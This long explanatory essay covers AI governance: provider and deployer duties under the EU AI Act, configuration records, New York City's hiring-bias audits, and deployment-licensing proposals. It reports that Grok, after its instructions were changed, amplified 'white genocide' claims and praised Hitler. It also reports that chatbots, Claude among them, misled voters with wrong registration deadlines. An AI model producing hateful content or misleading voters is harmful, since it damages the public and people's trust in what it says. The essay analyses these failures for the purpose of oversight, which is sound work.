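The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) requires the maker of a high-risk AI system to show that the system meets certain standards before selling it, and requires the customer to use it as instructed. For example, a European employer that uses AI to decide whom to interview will have legal duties, as will the company that made the software. Unlike an airline that wants to land in fog, the employer will not need a regulator's permission. A customer that changes the system or its purpose enough takes over the maker's duties. Most of these rules do not apply yet, because in July 2026 the EU postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028.

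### The legal categories

The Act's word for the maker is "provider". Under Article 3, a provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and sells it or puts it into use under its own name. An integrator that builds another company's model into its own product is the provider of that product. A deployer is an organization or person that uses a system under its own authority for anything other than private purposes. (In the Act, "operator" is a collective term for all these parties, not a word for the nurse or driver.)

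A party can be a deployer without technical control of the system. Under the Commission's November 2026 guidelines on transparency, which Jones Walker's *Label Me This* (2026) summarizes, the deployer is the party responsible for the decision to use the system and for how it is used. On that reading, a hospital is still the deployer when a contractor runs its software.

The provider sets the system's "intended purpose", which includes the context and conditions of use. Authorities determine it from the provider's instructions, sales material, public statements and technical documents, much as the FDA infers a device's intended use. "Reasonably foreseeable misuse" is use outside that purpose that could result from predictable human behavior or interaction with other systems.

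The provider must also carry out a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements. A "substantial modification" is a later change that the provider did not foresee or plan for in that assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose.

These terms cover two of the four descriptions of a system fairly well. The intended purpose corresponds to the system as intended, and the conformity assessment corresponds roughly to the system as approved. The Act has no separate category for the system as configured. A new setting matters legally if it departs from the instructions, creates a risk or amounts to a substantial modification.

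### Which systems are high-risk

Under Article 6, an AI system can be classed as high-risk in two ways. The first is if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that an outside body must check under the EU safety laws listed in Annex I. Many medical devices require such a check. A system is also generally high-risk if its intended purpose is listed in Annex III, which includes uses in recruitment, law enforcement, critical infrastructure and the triage of emergency patients.

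Several systems in the earlier cases would fall outside these duties. The Act excludes systems used only for military purposes. It also leaves the detailed rules for cars, aircraft and, since July 2026, machinery to the laws on those products. But a sepsis alarm would probably be high-risk as a medical device, and police face recognition is in Annex III.

### What each side owes

| | Provider | Deployer |
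|---|---|---|
| Risks | Identify and reduce them throughout the system's life (Article 9) | Monitor the system, and suspend its use if following the instructions may create a risk (Article 26) |
| Documents | Write technical documentation before sale (Article 11) and supply instructions for use (Article 13) | Follow the instructions (Article 26) |
| Human oversight | Make it possible for people to understand, override and stop the system (Article 14) | Assign people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support (Article 26) |
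| Logs | Build the system to record events automatically (Article 12) | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months (Article 26) |
| Serious incidents | Report them to the authorities, normally within 15 days (Article 73) | Tell the provider immediately, then the authorities (Article 26) |

Article 9 covers foreseeable misuse as well as proper use. The provider must first reduce the risks through design, as far as is technically feasible. It must then add safeguards against the risks that design cannot remove, and finally give deployers information and training. If this rule applied to Tesla's Autopilot, a sentence in the manual about suitable roads would do little to satisfy it, because the software could have restricted Autopilot to those roads.

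The instructions must state how accurate the system is, what circumstances could make it dangerous and which later changes the provider has already planned. They must also explain how to oversee the system and read its logs. A deployer that controls the input data must make sure they are relevant and representative enough for the system's intended purpose. A hospital that ran the hypothetical dosing pump on a ward with only cuff readings would probably break this rule.

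Article 12 requires logs to cover events that help identify a risk or a substantial modification, but it does not specify whether they must record changes of settings. The sensible reading is that logs should record when someone changes an alarm threshold or operating mode, though a provider could argue that the Article requires less.

### When an employer becomes the provider

Article 25 decides when a customer takes over the provider's duties. AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, a Commission page with the amended text, lists three ways:

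- putting its own name on a high-risk system
- substantially modifying a high-risk system
- changing the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk

*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) gives an example of the third. The paper comes from CERRE, a Brussels think tank, and members including Apple and Microsoft supported or contributed to the series. In the example, a company licenses a general chat system and builds a tool that sends it a job description and a batch of CVs, and gets back a ranked shortlist with reasons. The company has not retrained the model or altered its code, but it becomes the provider of a high-risk system because it has given a general system a purpose on the Annex III list, recruitment.

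The company must then do what a software vendor would have done. It has to assess the risks, write the technical documentation, set up logging and human oversight, and run a quality management system. For a hiring tool, it can carry out the conformity assessment itself. It must then declare that the tool complies, attach the CE mark, register the tool in an EU database, and afterwards monitor how it performs. Because the company also uses the tool, it has the deployer's duties too, including telling applicants about the tool. Breaking these rules can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower limit for smaller companies.

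An employer that did not train the model cannot easily document how it works, so Article 25 requires the original provider to help. The July 2026 amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), often called the Digital Omnibus, specifies that this help includes sufficient technical documentation, information on known limitations and ways the system fails, and access for testing. It also made refusing this help punishable by a fine.

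The original provider does not have these duties if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. An employer that ignores such a term still becomes the provider, but it has no right to the information it needs. Schnurr notes that a separate rule in Article 25 might offer a way around this. It requires companies that supply components of high-risk systems to agree in writing on what help they will give, and it has no such exception. It is unclear which rule would prevail.

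The vendor's terms may also determine who the provider is. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would treat a general system as high-risk if its maker presents it as broadly useful and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses. The maker would then have provider duties from the start, and an employer that used the system as sold might be only a deployer. The draft gives makers a strong reason to exclude hiring in their terms and leave those duties with the employer.

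### When it only changes a threshold

In another of Schnurr's examples, a retailer buys a hiring tool that a vendor has already assessed as a high-risk system. The personnel department uses the vendor's settings page to lower the score an applicant needs to reach the shortlist. The code, data and purpose do not change.

Whether this makes the retailer a provider depends first on what the vendor assessed. The vendor supplied the setting, so it expected customers to use it. But if the vendor tested scores from 70 to 90 and the retailer chooses 60, the assessment did not cover that choice, and it then matters whether the choice affects compliance.

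A lower threshold sounds harmless, since more people get through. It can still make the tool less fair. With invented figures for 1,000 men and 1,000 women:

| Score needed | Men shortlisted | Women shortlisted | Women's chance compared with men's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 200 | 100 | 50% |
| 60 | 500 | 200 | 40% |

More women reach the shortlist at the lower threshold, but their chances relative to men's are worse. If the vendor's documentation relied on the figures at a threshold of 80, lowering it could affect compliance and count as a substantial modification. The law does not specify how large the effect has to be.

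Even if the retailer stays a deployer, it must follow the instructions. Setting the score to 60 would break that duty if the instructions limited the setting to 70 or above. If the instructions gave no range, the retailer would have a good argument that it had done nothing wrong.

The vendor therefore chooses how wide a range of settings to assess. Testing a wide range costs more but lets customers adjust the tool freely. If the range is narrow, customers who need a setting outside it must reassess the system or accept one that suits them badly. Hospitals needed very different thresholds for Epic's newer sepsis model, so a narrow range would have served some of them poorly.

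Other changes are easier to classify, or unclear for different reasons:

| Change | Likely result under the Act |
|---|---|
| The retailer uses the tool to judge existing staff for promotion, with new data and video analysis | Probably a substantial modification |
| It uses the tool for every job it advertises, not just entry-level ones | Unclear, because the purpose grows but stays within recruitment |
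| It retrains the tool regularly on recent applications | Not a substantial modification if the original assessment planned for it and the results stay within its limits |
| The vendor replaces the underlying model with a newer one | Depends on whether the original assessment anticipated it |

Schnurr wants the Commission to publish lists of changes that do and do not count as substantial, and to consider a periodic check on whether many small updates add up to a substantial change. Such a check would make it harder for a company to present a major change as a series of minor ones. In May 2026 the Commission said it was preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, and the Omnibus also requires it to issue guidance on Article 26.

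A system's performance can also change without its provider or deployer modifying the system. Schnurr describes a hospital where one AI system scores patients' risk before surgery. A second uses the score to advise on anesthetic doses, and a third uses it to set alarm thresholds on the ward. The first system's vendor updates its model as planned, and the scores become more accurate for elderly patients. But the same score now means something different, and the ward alarm may perform worse. Nobody has substantially modified any one system, so Article 25 does not clearly make anyone responsible for testing them together.

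### General-purpose models and agents

All these tests compare a system with a purpose that somebody has already set and assessed, which a general chat system usually lacks. An employer that builds a CV-ranking tool has clearly chosen a new purpose. The case is less clear when a company gives everyone an AI assistant and a few people in the personnel department start using it to compare candidates. Article 6 exempts some systems that only do preparatory work, which might cover summarizing a CV. Comparing candidates' skills side by side is closer to making the hiring decision. Treating every such company as a provider would impose heavy duties on many firms that never decided to use AI for hiring.

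Agents create another difficulty because they can choose the steps toward a goal. A manager might tell an agent to fill a vacancy by Friday, and the agent might rank the applicants without being asked. Under Article 25, somebody must have modified the system's purpose, and here it is hard to say who did. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, the draft guidelines treat agents that coordinate their actions for a high-risk purpose as one system, so a company cannot avoid the rules by splitting the work among them. This helps to classify the system but does not settle who is responsible for it.

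Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue in *Regulating AI Agents* that the problem comes from the Act's assumptions that a system has clear boundaries when it goes into use, that its risks are fairly stable, and that its maker and user have distinct roles. An agent that acquires new tools or works through several companies' software fits none of these assumptions well. Schnurr says that added tools and changed safeguards could count as substantial changes, but only a system that was already high-risk has an assessment to compare them with.

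The Act also sets separate duties for providers of general-purpose models, the models on which such systems run. A company that modifies one can become its provider. Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, this happens when the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, which is the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. The guidelines' rough test is whether the modification uses more than a third of the computation that went into training the original. For a model trained with 10²⁵ operations, that is about 3.3 × 10²⁴. Few companies that adapt a model come close to this.

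The computing test is easy to apply but a poor measure of danger. A small amount of extra training can remove many of a model's refusals, and connecting a model to a live database requires no training. A company that made such a connection could still be the provider of the resulting AI system and would have heavy duties if that system were high-risk, though many coding agents would not be.

### What applies in December 2026

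The Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the main high-risk rules were due to start. Its preamble blames delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. The timetable is now:

| Rules | Apply from |
|---|---|
| First bans, including limits on live face recognition by police | 2 February 2025 |
| Measures to support staff's understanding of AI | 2 February 2025, relaxed in July 2026 |
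| Duties of general-purpose model providers | 2 August 2025 |
| Transparency, such as telling people they are talking to a chatbot | 2 August 2026 |
| Machine-readable marking by generative systems already on sale before August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Bans on AI that makes sexual images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk uses in Annex III, such as hiring | 2 December 2027, instead of 2 August 2026 |
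| High-risk products under Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028, instead of 2 August 2027 |

The postponement covers Articles 12, 13, 25 and 26. An employer that builds a hiring tool on a chat system therefore has none of the provider duties described above in December 2026, although data protection and discrimination law still apply. National authorities have had enforcement powers since August, but Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026) notes that enforcement can begin in practice only once countries have set up those authorities.

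Some systems will be exempt for longer. If a company lawfully sells one unit of a high-risk system before the relevant date, it can keep selling identical units without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. This spares companies from recertifying products already in use, but gives them a reason to delay improvements. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

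### Are the deployer's duties too thin?

*Beyond Safe Models* (Terren, 2025) argues that the deployer's duties are mostly procedural, such as keeping records and arranging human oversight. The Act does not address whether the organization has the capacity or incentives to use the system responsibly. A small recruitment firm falls under the same risk classification as a multinational with lawyers and auditors.

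Article 26 requires somewhat more than this. Overseers must have authority as well as training, so a hospital could not comply by assigning a nurse who is not allowed to override the system. A deployer that sees a risk must stop using the system. Public bodies and some private ones must also assess the effect on people's rights before using most Annex III systems. It still makes sense to put the heavier duties on the provider, which knows how the product works and can test it once for all its customers.

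But testing once was not enough for the sepsis model, and Article 26 does not expressly require a hospital to test the system on its own patients before relying on it. The assessment of people's rights would not make up for this, because it does not cover systems that are high-risk only as medical devices. A hospital could follow the instructions, train its staff and keep every log, and still discover after months of use that it had chosen a bad threshold.

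The Omnibus also weakened a duty that already applied to deployers. They previously had to ensure that staff had a sufficient understanding of AI. Now they must take measures to support that understanding, but the law states that they need not guarantee any particular level. The old rule was vague and probably hard to enforce against a small firm. However, training staff may not work, as with the Patriot crews.

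### Can a provider avoid liability by narrowing the purpose?

Because the intended purpose matters so much, a provider might describe its product narrowly and leave the risk to customers. The draft guidelines try to prevent this. Under them, a provider cannot rely on terms of service that exclude high-risk uses if its examples or marketing promote those uses. For example, a company could not forbid customers from using its product for hiring and then advertise it to recruiters. But the guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

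Whether software counts as a safety component of a product also depends on what could happen if it fails. Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* gives the example of software that improves the efficiency of a household gas appliance. Even if its maker describes it purely as a way to save fuel, the software is a safety component if a failure could produce carbon monoxide or cause a fire or explosion. The Omnibus later narrowed the definition by excluding systems used solely for efficiency or convenience, unless their failure would endanger health and safety, so the gas example should still hold.

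Annex III has no equivalent rule. A chat system that hundreds of employers use to rank applicants is not high-risk for its maker if the maker has clearly and consistently excluded that use. The duty to consider foreseeable misuse does not change this, since it applies only to systems that are already high-risk.

The new bans on sexual images show that the EU can write a rule that does not depend on a system's stated purpose. They cover a system if its maker intends it to produce such images, or if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the maker has not taken reasonable steps to prevent them. A similar rule for hiring or medical triage would cover a maker that knows its customers use its system for these purposes and does nothing to prevent it. That rule would be much harder to apply, because ranking job applicants uses the same abilities as ranking hotels, and a filter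 that blocked one might block the other.

Developers often have honest reasons for stating a narrow purpose. A developer that has never tested its model on emergency patients should say so, and a hospital that uses the model on them anyway should bear much of the responsibility. But the exception in Article 25 goes too far here, because it also frees the developer from telling the hospital about failures the developer already knows of. The law could let the developer exclude emergency use and still require it to disclose those failures.

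## Configuration records and deployment audits: what they catch and miss

The EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to keep logs, but it does not clearly require the logs to show when someone changes a setting. Engineers already track such changes through configuration management, which compares the running system with the approved one. Aircraft makers use it to check that each aircraft matches the approved design, and computer security teams use it to notice when someone has altered a server. In several of the earlier cases, nobody made this comparison.

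### Baseline, change control and comparison

Engineers start with a baseline, a description of the system that a responsible person has reviewed and approved. A server's baseline might list its software versions, the accounts with administrator rights and the network connections it accepts.

Under change control, anyone who wants to depart from the baseline must submit a request. Another person considers what the change could affect, tests it, and approves or rejects it. The team updates the baseline after an approval. Many organizations also have an emergency procedure for making urgent changes first and submitting them for review afterward.

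People forget to submit requests, or choose not to, so someone also has to compare the running system with the baseline. A program reads the actual settings every few minutes or hours and reports any difference, which engineers call drift. For files, it usually compares fingerprints, which are short codes calculated from a file's contents. Changing a single character changes the fingerprint, so the program can check thousands of files quickly without interpreting them.

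The program has to read the device itself, not a server's list of the updates it has sent.

An audit can correctly find that a system matches its approved configuration and still give false reassurance. If Uber had written a baseline for its test cars, the baseline would have listed Volvo's emergency braking as off, and the car that killed Elaine Herzberg would have matched it. Michigan's sepsis alerts had the same settings in April 2020 as before the pandemic, but the hospital's mix of patients had changed.

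### A record for an AI system

A record for an AI system needs some fields that a server's baseline lacks, such as the model's instructions and its operating mode. Suppose a water company uses a language model to advise on chlorine doses at a treatment plant. The company approved the system in January, and at two o'clock one morning in March a program compares it with the record:

| Field | Approved | Found running |
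|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Suggest chlorine doses at one plant | Same |
| Model version | Vendor's release of 4 November | Vendor reports the same release |
| Instructions | Version 14, fingerprint 7c1e | Fingerprint b092 |
| Thresholds | Suggest only doses expected to leave 0.5 to 2.0 milligrams of chlorine per liter | Same |
| Tools and permissions | Read sensors; post suggestions on the operator's screen | Can also send commands to the dosing pump |
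| Active safeguards | A separate controller blocks doses above a fixed limit; no internet access | Same |
| Mode | Advisory: the operator enters every dose | "Advisory" |
| Approver | Plant manager, 10 January | No approval for the two changes |
| Expiry | 10 April, or when the vendor changes the model | Still valid |

A software update has added an old paragraph to the model's instructions, and a contractor who gave the model access to the pump for a test forgot to revoke that access. The mode field still matches, but the model could now change a dose by itself. The company can safely remove the added paragraph and the extra permission immediately, because the operator can set doses by hand in the meantime. In a system that people could not run manually, an automatic shutdown might be more dangerous than the change.

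The expiry date makes somebody reconsider an old decision, which the AI Security Institute did not do in time with open internet access.

The model version is the hardest field to verify. The model runs on the vendor's computers, so the water company cannot calculate the model's fingerprint and has to trust the vendor. The company could ask the model the same test questions every night and compare the answers. But a language model's answers can vary even when nobody has changed the model, and a short list of questions would miss many real changes.

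### Grok's instructions

Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, is a useful test of such records because xAI started publishing Grok's instructions after one failure and then had another. Grok, which answers posts on the social network X, is not safety-critical, but like many agents that are, it follows a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that users do not normally see.

In February 2025 Grok briefly censored certain sources. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) reports that xAI blamed an unauthorized prompt change for this and for a second incident in May. At about 3:15 a.m. on 14 May, someone added an instruction to give a specific response on a political topic, and Grok then kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa. In a statement reproduced in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race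 relations freakout*, xAI said the change violated its internal policies.

xAI already had a review process, but whoever made the change got around it, as Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* explains. The company promised extra checks to prevent employees from changing the prompt without review, and a team to watch for bad answers around the clock. It also began publishing Grok's prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, so that the public could comment on every change.

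Less than two months later, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) gives xAI's account. At about 11 p.m. on 7 July, an update to other code in the system brought back old instructions. One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Others told it to match the tone of the post it was answering and to reply like a human. Together they led Grok to go along with extremist posts when it should have refused. The update ran for 16 hours.

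The programmer Simon Willison searched the history of xAI's published prompts for the line about political correctness and did not find it. In *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, he notes that xAI updated the public copy by hand, and he recommends publishing each new prompt automatically when it goes into use.

That would be an improvement, but it might not have caught this failure. The old instructions came in through other code, so a program that published only the usual prompt file could have missed them too. xAI needed to fingerprint the complete text that reached the model. Checking that fingerprint could have raised an alert on the night of the update, before staff noticed the bad replies the next morning.

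The alert would have shown only that the text had changed. A reviewer might well have approved the line about tone, since many companies want a chatbot to respond to the mood of a conversation. xAI itself had to run experiments to find out which lines caused the trouble. A change to the instructions therefore needs both a second reader and tests, such as running the chatbot on hostile conversations, before it goes live.

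In the apology quoted in KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025), xAI said the cause was "independent of the underlying language model". That explains what changed on 7 July, but it does not rule out the model as a contributing cause. Musk said that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", and a model with stronger training against hate speech might have refused to write the posts even with the same instructions.

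### Election answers and the developer interface

Without a record of the configuration, people can also disagree about what a test measured. Before the November 2026 US midterms, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good put voters' questions to seven chatbots and AI search tools. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) reports that 13.9 percent of October's answers about how to vote were outdated or inaccurate, and that 5.9 percent contained errors that could mislead a voter, for instance into missing a deadline. Claude's answers were wrong or outdated one time in three, compared with one in ten for ChatGPT. In one case, Claude gave Michigan voters registration deadlines later than the real ones.

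Anthropic replied that the researchers had done part of the work through its API, the interface that software developers use, so some of Claude's key safeguards may not have been active. The nonprofit said it had compared the API with the website in a separate internal study and found similar results.

The safeguards depend partly on the interface. According to *An update on our election safeguards* (2026), Anthropic trains the model to treat political views even-handedly. On its own website, Claude.ai, it also adds standing instructions on neutrality and a banner that directs people with questions about registration or polling places to a nonpartisan voting service. Claude can search the web for recent facts only when search is on. Someone who uses Claude through another company's app may therefore get the same model without the banner, and without search if the app's maker left it off.

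Both sides could be right. The banner offers a reliable source next to Claude's answer but does not correct the answer, so comparing only the answers might show no difference even if the website protected voters better. To settle the question, the testers would have to publish the model version, interface, instructions and search setting for each answer, and note whether a banner appeared. Anthropic could help by listing the safeguards its API lacks, since its spokesperson said only that some "may" have been inactive.

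Companies had used this explanation before. When journalists ran earlier election tests through APIs, Meta and Google representatives said the consumer chatbots would better reflect their work on accuracy, and Anthropic said its safeguards would reach its chatbot first (recounted in Proof News' *Leading AI Companies OpenAI and Anthropic Are Not Keeping Their Election Promises*). The point is reasonable for the companies' own websites, but voters also get answers through other companies' products.

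### New York City's hiring audits

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use some AI tools in hiring or promotion to have an outside auditor check those tools for race and sex bias every year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool.

The audit reports an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the selection rate of the most successful group. If 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women are selected, the women's ratio is 0.8. US regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination, but the city's law does not require any particular result.

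In *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 Cornell University students searched the websites of 391 employers for these documents, spending up to half an hour per employer. They found 18 audits and 13 notices, and only 11 employers had published both. The sample was largely companies that hire Cornell graduates, so it may not represent other employers. The students also could not see notices that companies send only after someone applies.

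The other employers had not necessarily broken the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other evidence, including a person's judgment. Two employers with identical software can therefore have different duties. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. An outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer is breaking the law, a situation the researchers call "null compliance".

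The published results looked surprisingly good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools, perhaps most, do worse than that, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then not published it. Employers have a reason to withhold a bad result, because it could help someone sue them for discrimination, while the city's fine for a single continuing violation would be at most $547,500 a year. The published figures are consistent with employers withholding bad results but cannot prove that they did.

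*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), a larger study, covers all 116 audits that the researchers could find by November 2024. The search took hundreds of hours because the city keeps no public collection. Some employers and auditors posted each new audit at the old one's web address, which erased the earlier results. Many audits lacked information on applicants' race or sex, and the researchers found that tools could often fall below 0.8 once they allowed for applicants whose data was missing.

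The law's measure can also miss the setting that matters most. For tools that give each applicant a score, the audit reports how many people in each group score above the median, whatever threshold the employer actually uses. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and the employer interviews the 200 with the highest scores:

| | Men | Women | Women's impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above the median score, as the audit reports | 520 | 480 | 0.92 |
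| Among the 200 interviewed | 130 | 70 | 0.54 |

In this invented case, the employer could publish a ratio of 0.92 even though women were little more than half as likely as men to get an interview. The city also lets employers combine their data with data from the same vendor's other customers. That helps a small company with few applicants, but the average can hide one employer's bad results. An audit of pooled data is closer to a test of the vendor's product than to a check of how one employer uses it.

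### The state's review of enforcement

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, mainly by responding to complaints. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published a review of the first two years of enforcement. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75 percent of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline were misrouted and never reached the department. One test caller was told to complain to the employer.

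The department examined 32 companies' audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. According to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, the department took the companies from researchers' lists of published audits. It therefore did not check companies that had published no audit.

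The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and had limited resources. It fully accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations, including better handling of complaints and closer review of audits, but declined to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about. This is a serious gap because rejected applicants rarely know that software scored their applications, let alone how much weight the employer gave the score.

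The department has since become more ambitious under a new commissioner. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This In New York City* (2026) describes plans to add 71 positions to a staff of 450, and a new research division with 36 data scientists, technologists and economists. In October 2026 the department proposed a rule to stop companies from escaping liability under consumer-protection law by blaming their technology. The law firm lists the hiring law among the department's tools but reports no case brought under it.

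### Audits of AI developers

According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, the companies that build the most powerful models. The law takes effect at the start of 2027, and the audits begin in 2028. It avoids one weakness of New York City's law because these developers are few and fairly easy to identify. But an audit of a developer will not show how a hospital or an employer has set up that developer's model.

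Two developers have already given evaluators access voluntarily. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six people from the evaluator METR access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions, according to *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

OpenAI followed in November with four groups: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

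These evaluators could check how employees use unreleased models, but an evaluator assigned to test one model may never see how staff use another. A delay in publication could also make a finding less useful, because the company may have released the model by the time the public reads the finding. Anthropic compared METR's staff to the examiners who work inside banks, but those examiners represent a regulator that can order a bank to change its practices, while METR can only report what it finds.

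### Proposals to license each deployment

Several recent proposals would go further and require approval for a particular use of a model. Konrad and colleagues propose six requirements for each use:

- most real use falls within the approved purpose
- someone can check the outputs
- the deployer monitors for failures
- a named party is responsible
- affected people can get reasons and appeal
- the deployer has set conditions for withdrawing approval

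If any requirement is missing, the use is not approved, however well the system does on the others. Live face recognition in New Orleans would have failed on the appeals requirement alone, since defendants often could not know that a match had led police to them. The scheme's weakness is that each requirement is judged only as present or absent, so a thin monitoring plan that passes counts as much as a good one.

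Saparning (2026), in *AI Deployment Authorisation*, proposes scores from 0 to 100 for risk (*R*), alignment (*A*), effects on third parties (*E*), human control (*C*) and the quality of records (*T*). A regulator would set a minimum, *τ*, for each kind of use and place, and approve a system only if:

min(*R*, *A*, *E*, *C*, *T*) ≥ *τ*

With a minimum of 70, a system that scored 85, 90, 80, 55 and 95 would fail because it scored 55 for human control, even though its average is 81. The rule works only if a high risk score means that the system is safe, although the paper defines risk as the probability and severity of harm. An approved system would get a digitally signed certificate listing its permitted scope, conditions and expiry date. A hospital's or insurer's software could check the certificate automatically, and the regulator could revoke it after an accident.

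A certificate of this kind could include everything in the water company's record. The scores are less convincing, because there is no agreed way to measure a system's alignment or its effects on society on a scale of 0 to 100. A regulator could issue the certificates without the scores.

Wang (2026) argues in *Final Authority in AI Governance* that developers should keep a strong say over the release of dangerous capabilities, but that the deployer should make the final decision on each high-impact action, such as moving sensitive data or changing a live system. The software would record the approval, the result and the assumptions behind the action. In the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, this argument would support the Pentagon on most uses.

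Wang's main reason is that the deployer knows the setting and bears the consequences, but it often bears only some of them. Uber paid a settlement, but Herzberg died, and a rejected applicant may never learn that an employer set its threshold badly. Approving each action works only if there are few actions. A manager approving 200 a day may give them as little thought as hospital staff give most infusion-pump warnings.

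No regulator appears to have adopted any of the three schemes. Some of their parts have long been used in other fields, including airlines' separate approvals for landing in fog and the signed certificates that let a browser verify a website's identity. Of the measures used in AI, New York City's audits have the longest record, and Anthropic's and OpenAI's embedded evaluators have only just started.

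### Cost, paperwork and secrecy

Software can do most of the work of recording a configuration, but people need time to review the changes. If a hospital had 30 AI systems, changed each one once a month and spent four hours on every review, it would need 1,440 hours a year, or most of one person's working time. A large hospital could spare that time, but a small clinic could not. Either could save time by fully reviewing only changes to permissions, safeguards, thresholds or modes, and using automatic tests for the rest. This risks missing harmful changes that look ordinary, such as the few lines of text behind Grok's July failure.

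New York City's experience supports the complaint that audits can become paperwork. Employers could decide that the law did not cover them, the main measure did not have to reflect the threshold they actually used, and the city hardly checked. Those were choices in one law, though, and a city could require audits to calculate the ratio at the threshold in use and ask every large employer whether it uses such a tool. A configuration record is also more than paperwork if software enforces it. For example, the water company's system could block the connection to the dosing pump unless the record contained a current approval for automatic mode.

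Companies have better reasons to keep their records secret than to keep no records. An attacker who knew the water company's thresholds and safeguards could look for a way around them, and a vendor may not want rivals to copy its instructions. Not all instructions need this protection, though. Grok's prompts are still public on xAI's GitHub page.

A company could keep its configuration record private and publish only the record's fingerprint and date. An investigator who later obtained the record could use the fingerprint to check whether anyone had altered it since. The fingerprint would not prove that the record was accurate in the first place, so an inspector would still need to examine the running system.

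Employers' fear of lawsuits is harder to deal with, because the information they want to hide is what a victim of discrimination would need. Gerchick and colleagues recommend a central archive that preserves old audits. The city could require employers to send their full audits there and let city staff see the results that employers do not want to publish. Keeping some results confidential would weaken the law's original aim of letting job seekers compare employers, but the students' search suggests that few could have done so anyway.
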